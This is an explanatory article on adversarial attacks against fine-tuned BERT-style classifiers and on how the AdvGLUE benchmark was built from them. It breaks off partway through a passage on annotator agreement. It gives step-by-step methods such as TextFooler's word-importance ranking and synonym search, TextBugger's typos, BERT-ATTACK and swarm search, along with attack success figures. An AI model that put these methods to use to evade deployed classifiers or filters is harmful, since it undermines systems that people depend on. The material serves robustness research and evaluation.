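# Adversarial robustness of BERT-style language models: the AdvGLUE benchmark and the role of overfitting in fine-tuning

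## Fine-tuned language models and adversarial text

BERT-style language models, or encoders, are neural networks that turn text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A small classifier then uses these vectors to predict a label, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. Developers first train the encoder on a large collection of unlabelled text, then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. Google researchers published BERT in 2018, and RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and DeBERTa followed. These models classify ordinary text very well but do much worse on adversarial text, which someone has altered so that the model gets the answer wrong while a human reader would still get it right.

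ELECTRA-large averages 93.16 out of 100 on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests, but only 41.69 on AdvGLUE, which poses the same five tasks with adversarial text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), who built AdvGLUE, report both scores in *Adversarial GLUE*. They trained the model on the ordinary GLUE training data in both cases, so only the test text differs.

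### From a sentence to a prediction

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses a line from a film review: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." Any reader would understand that the reviewer disliked the film. BERT's developers, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), explain in *BERT* how the model classifies such a sentence.

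BERT first splits the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is usually one piece, while a rarer one is split into several, such as "flight" and "less" for "flightless". BERT puts a special marker before the first piece, then converts each piece into a vector, called an embedding, with 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large. It adds a second vector for the piece's position and a third that indicates whether the piece belongs to the first or second text, for tasks that compare two.

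The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted mix of the vectors at all positions. The model computes the weights from these vectors. The words "skip" and "film" can therefore affect each other's vectors.

After the last layer the classifier uses a single vector, the one at the opening marker. Call it C. Multiplying C by a matrix W with one row per label gives one score s per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

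p(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), where s = CWᵀ

Suppose the scores for the review are 2 for "negative" and −1 for "positive", which gives "negative" a probability of about 0.95. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y), where y is the correct label. If the correct label is "negative", the loss is about 0.05. If the model had given the correct label a probability of only 0.01, the loss would have been 4.6. Training computes the gradient of the loss (how much it would change if each parameter changed slightly) and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss never quite reaches zero, so even when the answer is already right at 0.95, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probability to 0.99.

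Adding a single letter can change a model's prediction. Morris and colleagues found that replacing "film" with "films" did this to a BERT model trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The substitution changes the vector at one position, and the attention layers spread the difference to all the others. A typo is a cruder change because it can replace one familiar vector with several. In one AdvGLUE example, "bubble" becomes "bybble", which is very unlikely to be in the vocabulary, so the model receives vectors for fragments of the word instead.

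### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Most of what an encoder learns comes from pre-training, which needs no labels. In BERT's main pre-training task, the model predicts a randomly chosen 15% of the word pieces in a text. A mask symbol replaces 80% of the chosen pieces, a random piece replaces 10%, and the remaining 10% stay unchanged. If "hairy" is chosen in "my dog is hairy", the model usually sees a mask in its place, but occasionally sees "my dog is apple". Devlin and colleagues chose this mixture because the mask symbol never appears in later use, so a model trained only on masks would then face a different kind of input. They trained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia for about 40 epochs, or passes through the data.

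Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) changed the pretraining task for *ELECTRA*. A small second network fills the masked places with plausible words, and the main model decides whether each word in the text is original or a replacement. The model therefore learns from all positions instead of 15% of them. ELECTRA scored 41.69 on AdvGLUE, where word swaps and typos make up about half of the test set. This score is little evidence that training to detect replaced words helps a model handle swapped ones.

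Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained parameters, adds a new classifier on top and updates all the parameters using labelled examples. For two labels on BERT-large, the classifier has only 2,048 weights, compared with 340 million parameters in the pre-trained model. Devlin and colleagues recommend two to four epochs, batches of 16 or 32 examples, and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) between 0.00002 and 0.00005, compared with 0.0001 in pre-training. Fine-tuning for any of their results takes at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors.

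Fine-tuning BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so its developers repeated it several times with a different random order of examples and a different initial classifier, and kept the best run. Clark and colleagues report the median of ten runs for much the same reason. A difference of a point or two between single runs on a small task is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

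### Five tasks from GLUE

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled *GLUE* from nine existing datasets, and AdvGLUE uses five of them. The sizes and examples below come from Hugging Face's *GLUE* dataset card, except the MNLI example, which comes from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019).

| Task | What the model must decide | Example and correct label | Training examples |
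|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | "hide new secretions from the parental units": negative | 67,349 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | "How is the life of a math student?" beside a question about preparing for an exam: no | 363,846 |
| MNLI | Does a premise entail a hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | A speaker recalls the Cardinals as mostly a losing team; "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won": contradiction | 392,702 |
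| QNLI | Does a sentence from Wikipedia contain the answer to a question? | "When did the third Digimon series begin?" beside a sentence about the series' darker tone: no | 104,743 |
| RTE | Does one sentence entail another? | "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet"; "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq": no | 2,490 |

MNLI has three possible labels and the other tasks have two, so random guessing would average in the mid-forties. ELECTRA-large's AdvGLUE average is below that.

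RTE and MNLI are nearly the same task, but MNLI has about 158 times as many training examples. For their AdvGLUE tests, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ELECTRA-large for ten epochs on RTE and two on MNLI, in batches of 32. That comes to roughly 780 updates on RTE and 24,500 on MNLI.

Training repeatedly on so little data makes overfitting more likely. In the ordinary sense, a model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training examples that do not hold for other examples from the same source. If the word "soundtrack" occurred only in negative training reviews, a model could lower its training loss by treating the word as evidence of a negative review. Such patterns are common in 2,490 examples and tend to disappear in 393,000.

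Researchers usually check for overfitting with held-out examples, which are not used in training. Loss on the training examples keeps falling, while loss on the held-out examples falls and then rises. Early stopping ends training near the point where held-out loss starts to rise. Held-out accuracy may not show this rise. Suppose the model misclassifies a held-out review, giving the correct label a probability of 0.4, and further training lowers that probability to 0.01. The review still counts as one error, but its loss increases from 0.9 to 4.6.

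None of this involves altered text. ELECTRA-large's score of 93.16 is its accuracy on held-out examples, so checking held-out accuracy would not have revealed a problem.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Write f(x) for the label that a model predicts for a text x, and y for the correct label. Start from a text that the model gets right, so f(x) = y. An adversarial example is a text x′ that meets three conditions:

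- x′ belongs to A(x), a set of allowed alterations of x
- the correct label of x′ is still y
- f(x′) ≠ y

A computer can check the last condition, and the first if the set has a precise definition, but the second needs a human. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the widely used attack TextFooler, therefore omits the second condition from its definition. The definition requires that f(x′) ≠ f(x) and that Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where Sim is a similarity score that software computes in place of human judgment and ε is a threshold.

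The contents of A(x) depend on the attacker's purpose. Morris and colleagues sort the possible constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with changes to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" "Winter's day" changes the meaning, "I compares thee" breaks the grammar, "5umm3r's" strays too far from the original spelling, and "gonna" makes a reader suspect tampering. A change that keeps the meaning usually keeps the label too, but not always. In a task that classifies text as modern or Shakespearean English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label.

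The definition is much easier to apply to images. A(x) is usually the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. These images look identical to the original, so the correct label stays the same. Finding x′ is also easy, because the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to shift each pixel, and any small shift produces another image.

Adversarial examples are harder to search for in text because words are discrete. The embeddings have a gradient, but a small shift in the vector for "film" leads to a point that matches no word. The attacker has to replace whole words, and a twenty-word review with 50 candidate substitutes for each word has about 10³⁴ versions. Gradients can still guide the choice. *HotFlip* (2017) uses them to estimate which replacement would raise the loss most, and *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*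 (2021) searches over word probabilities, which vary smoothly, instead of over words.

The requirement that the meaning stay the same is the worse problem, because a reader can always see that a word has changed. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction went from positive to negative, which was reasonable given the change in meaning. When Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, the average answer was 3.28 on a scale where 4 stands for "agree". They then tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgment and added a grammar checker, and the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that in cases like the motorbike example, the flaw is in the similarity model and not in the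 classifier under attack. A high success rate may therefore result as much from lax checks as from a weak classifier.

### Live attacks and fixed test sets

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. In a white-box attack, they have its parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, they can only submit texts and see the output. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) further divides black-box attacks by whether the output includes probabilities or only a label. Probabilities help the attacker a great deal because they show whether a change has brought the model closer to a mistake, even when the label stays the same.

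TextFooler needs only the model's output probabilities. Jin and colleagues ran it against BERT on film reviews averaging twenty words, and accuracy dropped from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack changed about one word in six and made 166 queries per review. TextFooler is a live attack, meaning that it searches for an alteration of each test text that fools the model being tested. The resulting accuracy under attack is too low if the checker accepts alterations that change the meaning, as TextFooler's does, and too high if the search misses alterations that would have worked.

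AdvGLUE gives every model the same 4,978 test texts. Some come from automatic attacks on BERT and RoBERTa models, people wrote others, and the rest follow simple templates. The texts from automatic attacks therefore have to transfer, meaning they have to fool models they weren't made for. A fixed test set makes models directly comparable, and people need to check each text only once. But the texts don't target the particular weaknesses of the model under test, so a model may score well on AdvGLUE and still fail badly under a live attack. The organisers kept the test texts hidden at first, then released them with annotations on AdvGLUE's website in January 2024, so the training data of any later model may include them.

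## How attacks find wording that fools a model

AdvGLUE takes its test texts from 14 sources. Five are programs that change individual words, five rewrite a sentence or add something irrelevant to it, and four are collections that people wrote or built from templates. A program that changes words has to select which words to change, what to replace them with, and which combination of changes to keep. TextFooler does this fairly simply, and the other four word-changing programs are easiest to understand as variations on it.

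### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler starts from a text that the model classifies correctly. It deletes the first word and submits what remains, then puts the word back, deletes the second, and so on through the text. Each time it records the probability that the model gives to the correct label y. The importance of a word w is the drop that its deletion causes:

I(w) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without w)

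If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance score. It then sorts the words by score and leaves out function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

The attack depends heavily on this ranking. Jin and colleagues reran TextFooler on BERT, choosing the words to replace at random but changing the same share of each text. Accuracy on short film reviews fell to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when the attack used the ranking. On news articles the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%. BERT is therefore fairly robust to arbitrary synonym swaps, but not to swaps of the few words its prediction depends on.

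For the most important word, TextFooler then looks for a replacement:

1. It fetches up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word's embedding. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. These embeddings are not BERT's own. They come from a separate set that its makers adjusted to bring synonyms together.
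2. It removes candidates that are a different part of speech from the original.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the result with the earlier version, using a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder that turns a sentence into a vector. Candidates below a similarity threshold drop out.
4. It submits the surviving texts to the model. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability most, and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

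The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best available step and never revises an earlier one. It fails if it runs out of words before the label changes.

Take the review "A tedious film with a clumsy script", which a model labels negative with a probability of 0.96. All the probabilities and candidate words in this example are invented. Deleting the content words one at a time gives these results:

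| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| tedious | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| clumsy | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| script | 0.94 | 0.02 |

TextFooler begins with "tedious". Its nearest neighbors in the embeddings are "boring", "wearisome", "boredom" and "slow". The part-of-speech filter removes "boredom", and the sentence comparison removes "slow". With "boring" the probability of "negative" rises to 0.97, and with "wearisome" it falls to 0.70. Neither changes the label, so the attack keeps "wearisome" and moves on to "clumsy". The probability is 0.62 with "gauche", 0.47 with "graceless" and 0.41 with "bumbling", so the last two change the label to positive. Although "bumbling" lowers the probability further, "graceless" is closer to the original by the sentence encoder's measure, so the attack returns "A wearisome film with a graceless script". Any reader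 would still call that a bad review. The search took 13 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions (it tests function words before discarding them) and five for the replacements.

Real candidate replacements are often worse than these. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the attack replaced "shows" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other" with "testify", a synonym for a different sense of the word. In a textual entailment task, replacing "kid" with "girl" can change the correct answer, because a premise about a kid does not entail a claim about a girl. The sentence comparison catches some bad candidates. In "a south of the border melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "mise" when it ran without the comparison, and with "spot" when it used it. But the published pseudocode compares each candidate sentence with the text as altered so far, not with the original,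 so small losses of meaning can add up.

### Typos and word pieces

Like TextFooler, TextBugger ranks words by importance, but it mostly misspells them instead of replacing them with synonyms. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions. With access to the model's parameters, the attack ranks words by the gradient of the correct label's probability. Without that access, it ranks them by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does. For a long text, this second version first submits each sentence separately, sets aside those that the model labels differently from the whole text, and starts with the remaining sentence that the model classifies most confidently.

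For each important word, TextBugger tries five changes and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. It can turn "foolish" into "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly". For AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues used only the changes to characters, including replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard.

TextBugger originally targeted older models with a fixed dictionary of whole words. These models give every word outside the dictionary the same vector, so if a misspelling isn't in the dictionary, the model can't tell which word was misspelled. BERT instead splits the misspelling into pieces. It takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, then repeats this on the rest. If "foolish" is in the vocabulary but "folish" is not, the misspelling might split into "fo" and "lish". Those pieces appeared in other words during pre-training,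 so neither vector represents what the model learned about "foolish".

An inserted space does similar damage. The vocabulary has separate entries for pieces that begin a word and pieces that continue one. One AdvGLUE example changes "huge influx" to "hu ge influx", so the model treats "ge" as the start of a new word. BERT's later layers can sometimes make up for this using the context and the fragments. When they can't, a typo in an important word has roughly the effect of deleting it, and the important words are those already ranked as the most harmful to delete.

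Random errors are much less harmful than targeted changes. When Li, Ji and colleagues altered a random 10% of the words, they fooled the older models at most 2.7% of the time. Their TextBugger attack succeeded in 80% to 95% of cases while changing between 4% and 10% of the words. It also fooled Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial sentiment services on every long film review tested, changing 1.2% of the words for Amazon's and 5.7% for Microsoft's. These results are from 2018, and the companies told the researchers that they would fix the problem in their next versions.

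### Replacements from a language model

TextFooler offers the same synonyms for a word wherever it occurs, which is how "testify" came to replace "shows". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the surrounding text to choose candidates. It gets them from a second copy of BERT that has only the original pre-training, which taught it to predict which words fit a given place in a sentence.

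The attack replaces each word in turn with the mask symbol and ranks the words by how much the correct label's score (not its probability) drops. It then runs the original text through the pre-trained BERT once, with no words masked, and takes the most probable words at each position as candidate replacements. AdvGLUE's version takes 48 per position. Leaving the words visible keeps the predictions closer to their meaning, whereas if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT could predict "dog" just as readily. If a word consists of several pieces, the attack combines the predictions for the pieces and ranks the combinations by fluency, as measured by the language model.

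A language model can't reliably distinguish synonyms from antonyms, because words like "good" and "bad" fit into many of the same sentences. BERT-ATTACK therefore uses a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks. Other poor candidates still get through. One AdvGLUE example changes "far less funny than the original" to "far smaller funny than the original". The BERT-ATTACK paper shows a better substitution in a long, glowing film review, where "highly recommend" became "inordinately recommend" and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative.

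Li, Ma and colleagues also asked people to label original and altered texts. Human accuracy was lower on the altered texts, falling from 91% to 85% on IMDB film reviews and from 90% to 70% on MNLI sentence pairs. A good part of the attack's success on MNLI therefore comes from changes that also mislead people.

### How far the two attacks cut BERT's accuracy

The results of TextFooler (2019) and BERT-ATTACK (2020) remain the usual reference point for attacks on encoders. Both papers attack a fine-tuned BERT-base, and each result covers 1,000 test texts. On SNLI and MNLI, two similar collections of sentence pairs, the results are for attacks that change only the second sentence of each pair.

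| Dataset and average length | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | Words changed | Queries | After BERT-ATTACK | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews, 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 | – | – | – |
| IMDB film reviews, 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| Yelp reviews, 152 words | 97.0% / 95.6% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
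| AG News topics, 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| Fake news, 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |
| SNLI, 8 words | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |
| MNLI (matched), 11 words | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 | 7.9% | 8.8% | 19 |

The two papers give different starting accuracies for Yelp, and the table lists the TextFooler paper's figure first. The BERT-ATTACK paper also gives slightly lower figures for TextFooler's changes and queries on that dataset.

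TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK both bring accuracy below 20% on every dataset, but the number of words they change can differ greatly. On the fake news articles, TextFooler altered about 100 words per article and BERT-ATTACK about ten. On SNLI, either attack needed only one or two. TextFooler was the stronger attack there, which fits Li, Ma and colleagues' own remark that predictions from context work less well on very short texts. The attacks also apply different checks (BERT-ATTACK has no part-of-speech filter, for example), so the results don't reflect only how each attack finds words. The strictness of the checks matters a lot, since Morris and colleagues brought TextFooler's success rate below 20% by tightening them.

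BERT-ATTACK was nearly as effective against a larger model, cutting BERT-large's accuracy to 12.4% on IMDB and 13.2% on MNLI, at most a few points above BERT-base's. But texts made to fool BERT-base were much less effective against BERT-large, which classified 86% of them correctly on IMDB and 43% on MNLI. Most of the altered IMDB reviews therefore exploited something particular to BERT-base, even though BERT-large is a bigger version of the same model.

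### Searching over combinations of words

A greedy search can miss combinations that work. Two replacements may change the label together even though neither looks promising alone, and TextFooler would discard both. SememePSO instead searches over whole combinations. It takes its candidate words from HowNet, a knowledge base that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, or sememes. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) allow one word to replace another if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other.

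This produces 11 to 14 candidates per word on average, compared with three or four from a thesaurus or from embeddings, but the candidates are not always synonyms. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", the candidates from HowNet include "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and dozens more. Swapping one food for another rarely changes whether a review is favourable, but it can easily change whether one sentence entails another.

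To search the combinations, SememePSO uses particle swarm optimisation, a method that imitates the movement of flocks of birds. It works as follows:

- The attack makes 60 copies of the text and replaces one random word in each.
- It submits every copy to the model and scores it by the probability of the wrong label that the attacker wants.
- It records the best version that each copy has reached so far, and the best version in the whole swarm.
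- Each copy then takes over some words from its own best version and some from the swarm's best, and may also receive a random new replacement.
- The attack repeats this for up to 20 rounds and stops as soon as one copy changes the label.

In early rounds, each copy moves mainly toward its own best version so far, which keeps the swarm spread out. Later, the copies move mainly toward the best version found by the whole swarm. Unlike TextFooler, the method can undo a replacement that doesn't help, but a full search takes more than a thousand queries.

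Against BERT, SememePSO succeeded on 91.2% of short film reviews from SST-2. A greedy search over the same candidates succeeded on 74.8%, and a greedy search over thesaurus synonyms succeeded on 64.6%. The larger choice of words and the better search therefore both contributed. Human readers gave the original label to 72% of the successful texts, compared with 90% of unaltered reviews. Some candidates can change a sentence's meaning. In one AdvGLUE example, the attack replaced "influenced" with "infected" in a question about people who have "influenced your life the most".

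CompAttack, which Wang and colleagues describe in the AdvGLUE paper, requires the model's parameters and uses gradients in place of trial and error. It searches for a change e* to the text's embeddings that minimises

‖e*‖ + c · g(x′)

The first term measures the size of the change. The second, g, decreases as the model comes closer to giving the altered text x′ the wrong label, and the constant c sets the balance between them. Because embeddings are continuous, gradient descent can lower this sum in small steps. The result still has to correspond to real text, so CompAttack keeps the search close to a set of allowed replacements: typos like TextBugger's, related words from the dictionary database WordNet, and words that BERT represents by similar vectors. It can mix a misspelling in one place with a synonym in another. CompAttack produced the change from "bubble" to "bybble".

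### Rewriting the whole sentence

Gradients can also guide changes to a whole sentence. Boxin Wang, who later led the work on AdvGLUE, developed such an attack, *T3*, with Pei and other colleagues (2019). They trained a network to turn a sentence and its grammatical tree into vectors and then rebuild the sentence from them. T3 shifts the vectors by gradient descent until the rebuilt sentence produces the label the attacker wants. It minimises the same kind of sum as CompAttack. Here g is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the wanted label, with a lower limit so that the search doesn't push further than needed. If the scores are 2 for "negative" and −1 for "positive", and the attacker wants "positive", g is 3. The attack succeeds once g drops below zero.

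Choosing each word in the rebuilt sentence is a discrete step with no gradient, so T3 uses a smooth approximation during the search. Changing the vector at the root of the tree can affect the entire sentence, while changes at the leaves affect individual words. In the original experiments, T3 added the new sentence to a text without changing the rest. In one case, it put "I kept expecting to see chickens and chickens walking around" in front of a scathing restaurant review, and a classifier's rating went from the most negative to the most positive. AdvGLUE instead uses changes at the root to alter the sentence itself. In its example, the only difference is that "has" becomes "had".

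A syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) rewrites a sentence to fit a given grammatical pattern. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained it on pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different grammar. The pairs came from a collection of more than 50 million English paraphrases, which other researchers had made by machine-translating the Czech half of a Czech-English collection into English. A parser labelled the grammar of each sentence so that the network could learn to produce a paraphrase with a requested structure. In one example, SCPN turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", which changed a sentiment classifier's answer from correct to wrong.

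SCPN generates paraphrases without querying the model under attack. Iyyer and colleagues used it to paraphrase each text with ten patterns and counted the text as broken if at least one paraphrase fooled the classifier. This happened to 41.8% of film-review sentences, though the classifier was an older type of network, not BERT. Someone who wants a single adversarial text still has to choose among the ten paraphrases. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) submits every paraphrase to the model and picks the one that scores highest on misleading it and on preserving the meaning.

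AdvFever rewords sentences with handwritten rules and uses no neural network. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) presents 65 rules for rewording short factual claims, and AdvGLUE uses the 23 that preserve the meaning. One rule turns "X is a Y" into "There exists a Y called X". The complete set of rules lowered the accuracy of six fact-checking systems by between 11 and 29 points. The rules work less well on other kinds of text. They turned "I'll bet the video game is a lot more fun than the film" into a garbled sentence that begins "There exists a lot more fun" and ends by using "I'll bet the video game" as a name. The rules don't search for a model's weak spots, and they fooled the models attacked during AdvGLUE's construction less than 7% of the time on every task, while T3 succeeded more than 90% of the time on four of the five.

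### Adding distractions

Other attacks keep the original wording and add text that should not change the label. The StressTest collection adds statements that are always true. If a premise entails a hypothesis, it also entails the hypothesis plus "and true is true", so the correct label stays the same. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) uses these additions to test whether a model relies on simple cues. The added words lower the proportion of words the two sentences share, which affects a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment. Another version, "and false is not true", adds a negation that a model may treat as a sign of contradiction.

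A third version repeats "and true is true" five times to make one sentence much longer than the other. AdvGLUE adds the repeated phrase to the hypothesis, although *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) describes the test as adding it to the premise. People don't normally write like this, so failures on these texts are better evidence that a model uses shortcuts than that it would fail in ordinary use.

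CheckList, a method for testing particular abilities of language models, uses random web addresses and user handles, like those in social media posts, as a more natural distraction. In one AdvGLUE example, a question asks for the population of the Dutch Republic before an emigration, and the accompanying sentence does not contain the answer because it breaks off just before the figure. Adding a meaningless link to the end of the question changed the models' prediction from a correct "no" to "yes". AdvGLUE does not use distractions on QQP, which compares the meanings of two questions, because the added text might make those meanings differ.

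### Examples that people wrote

CheckList and StressTest are also among AdvGLUE's four human-written sources, and their sentences are built from templates designed by experts. AdvGLUE uses CheckList's tests of negation and of the order of events. For example, "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying" is a positive review, but the tested models labelled it negative. From StressTest, AdvGLUE takes problems about numbers. In one, the statement that a couple could clean their house in 3 hours implies that they could clean it in less than 6, but the models labelled the pair a contradiction.

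People wrote the sentence pairs in ANLI to fool a particular model. Researchers then trained a stronger model on those pairs, and the writers had to fool that model in the next round. In one pair, the premise describes a Slovakian fashion model who has appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia*, and the hypothesis is that she lives in Italy. The premise doesn't establish where she lives, so the correct label is "neutral", but the models predicted "contradiction".

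AdvSQuAD, originally an attack on systems that find answers in a paragraph, adds a sentence that shares words with the question and looks like an answer to it. For QNLI, AdvGLUE pairs the question with only this distracting sentence. In one example, the question is "What day was the Super Bowl played on?" and the sentence is "The Champ Bowl was played on August 18th,1991", which the models wrongly accept as an answer.

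Most of these texts aren't adversarial examples in the sense used for the automatic attacks, because there is no earlier version that the model got right. A model may fail on the cleaning problem because it can't reason about numbers, whatever the wording. Training that makes a model steadier under small changes would not necessarily fix that failure.

### Later attacks

More recent attacks on encoders reuse many of these parts. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) uses SememePSO's swarm search but replaces a word with one that readers can connect to it through a chain of associations. It favours short chains so that people can still work out the meaning. *Breaking BERT* (2025) uses gradients to push a classifier of Twitter posts towards a specific wrong label. It also describes BAE, a 2020 attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan. Like BERT-ATTACK,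 BAE takes its words from a masked language model, but it inserts words as well as replacing them.

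## How AdvGLUE was built and what its score measures

Most of the text that attack programs produce is unusable in a test, because some of it no longer means what the original meant and much of it fools only the model under attack. Wang and colleagues discarded about nine in ten of the texts that had fooled a model. The rules they used to choose the rest strongly affect what an AdvGLUE score means.

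### From GLUE sentences to test texts

Wang and colleagues took their starting texts from GLUE's development sets, the labelled examples that developers use to check a model while building it. They used all 872 review sentences from SST-2 and all 277 sentence pairs from RTE, and drew samples of 1,000 from the larger sets for QQP, QNLI and MNLI. MNLI's development set has a matched half, from the same kinds of writing as the training data, and a mismatched half, from other kinds.

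They then fine-tuned three surrogate models on GLUE: a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, which pools the predictions of several. They ran the five word-changing attacks and the three sentence-rewriting attacks against these surrogates. A text that fooled one surrogate then had to pass four checks:

1. It had to fool the other two surrogates as well.
2. It had to stay close to the original. For the word-changing attacks, this meant changing at most 15% of the words, or three words in a twenty-word review. For rewritten sentences, Wang and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares two sentences through the vectors that an encoder gives their words, and kept the highest-scoring texts from each attack.
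3. Five people labelled it, and at least four had to choose the same label.
4. That label had to be the original one.

The 15% limit is strict for some attacks, since TextFooler changed more than that on average in its own tests on short film reviews.

The labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. For every task, 100 people each labeled 20 ordinary GLUE examples, and those who got at least 85% right could go on to label the altered texts. Seventy people qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI.

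Wang and colleagues skipped these checks for the distraction texts and the human-written examples, because they considered them valid by definition or already checked. They sampled about as many texts from each of these sources as the average attack had contributed. Finally, they randomly assigned 90% of the original texts to the test set and 10% to a public development set, and put each altered text in the same set as its original.

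### How many texts the checks removed

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly classified texts that an attack turns into errors. If x is an original text, x′ its altered version, y the correct label and f the surrogate, then

ASR = Σ 1[f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y] / Σ 1[f(x) = y]

Both sums run over the original texts, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. (The AdvGLUE paper prints the division inside the sum, which would mean dividing by zero for every text that the surrogate already gets wrong. The ratio of two sums is presumably what Wang and colleagues calculated.) The curated success rate has the same denominator but counts only altered texts that passed all the checks. The filter rate is the share of successes that the checks removed:

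filter rate = 1 − curated ASR / ASR

On SST-2, TextFooler had a success rate of 95.4% and a curated success rate of 9.0%. For every 1,000 reviews that a surrogate had classified correctly, TextFooler found about 954 alterations that fooled the surrogate, and about 90 of these were usable. The filter rate, which is the share of successful alterations that were discarded, was 90.6%.

Filtering reduced the average success rate of the eight attacks from 63.5% to 6.5% on SST-2 and from 65.5% to 3.8% on MNLI. The average filter rate was 85.8% on SST-2, 93.4% on MNLI, and about 91% across the five tasks. The SST-2 average would be nearer 90% without AdvFever, which hardly ever fooled the surrogate models and had only 60% of its few successful examples filtered out.

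The AdvGLUE paper's abstract attributes this 90% loss to texts that changed the meaning or also misled people. Its own breakdown for the word-changing attacks is different:

| What happened to texts that fooled a surrogate | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected: did not fool all three surrogates | 61.5% | 41.4% |
| Rejected: changed more than 15% of the words | 16.0% | 39.4% |
| Rejected: fewer than four annotators agreed | 8.1% | 8.6% |
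| Rejected: annotators agreed on a different label | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Kept | 10.4% | 5.6% |

Most of the rejected texts never reached human annotators. The annotators saw only 22% of the SST-2 texts and 19% of the MNLI texts, and they rejected 53% and 71% of those, respectively.

These shares are high for texts that had already met the limit on changed words, but the first check probably raised them. If an alteration really turns a negative review into a positive one, every competent model will change its answer, and the text will count as having fooled all three surrogates. Requiring transfer therefore favours texts whose meaning has changed, and the annotators probably saw more of these than in an average sample of attack output.

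The share of texts that annotators rejected also depends heavily on the attack. On SST-2, they rejected 63% of the TextFooler synonym swaps they saw and 22% of TextBugger's misspellings. On MNLI, the figures were 78% and 35%. A typo rarely changes a sentence's meaning for a reader, while a poor synonym often does. This is partly why typos are AdvGLUE's largest word-changing category, with 933 test texts compared with TextFooler's 431.

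### How far the annotators agreed

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

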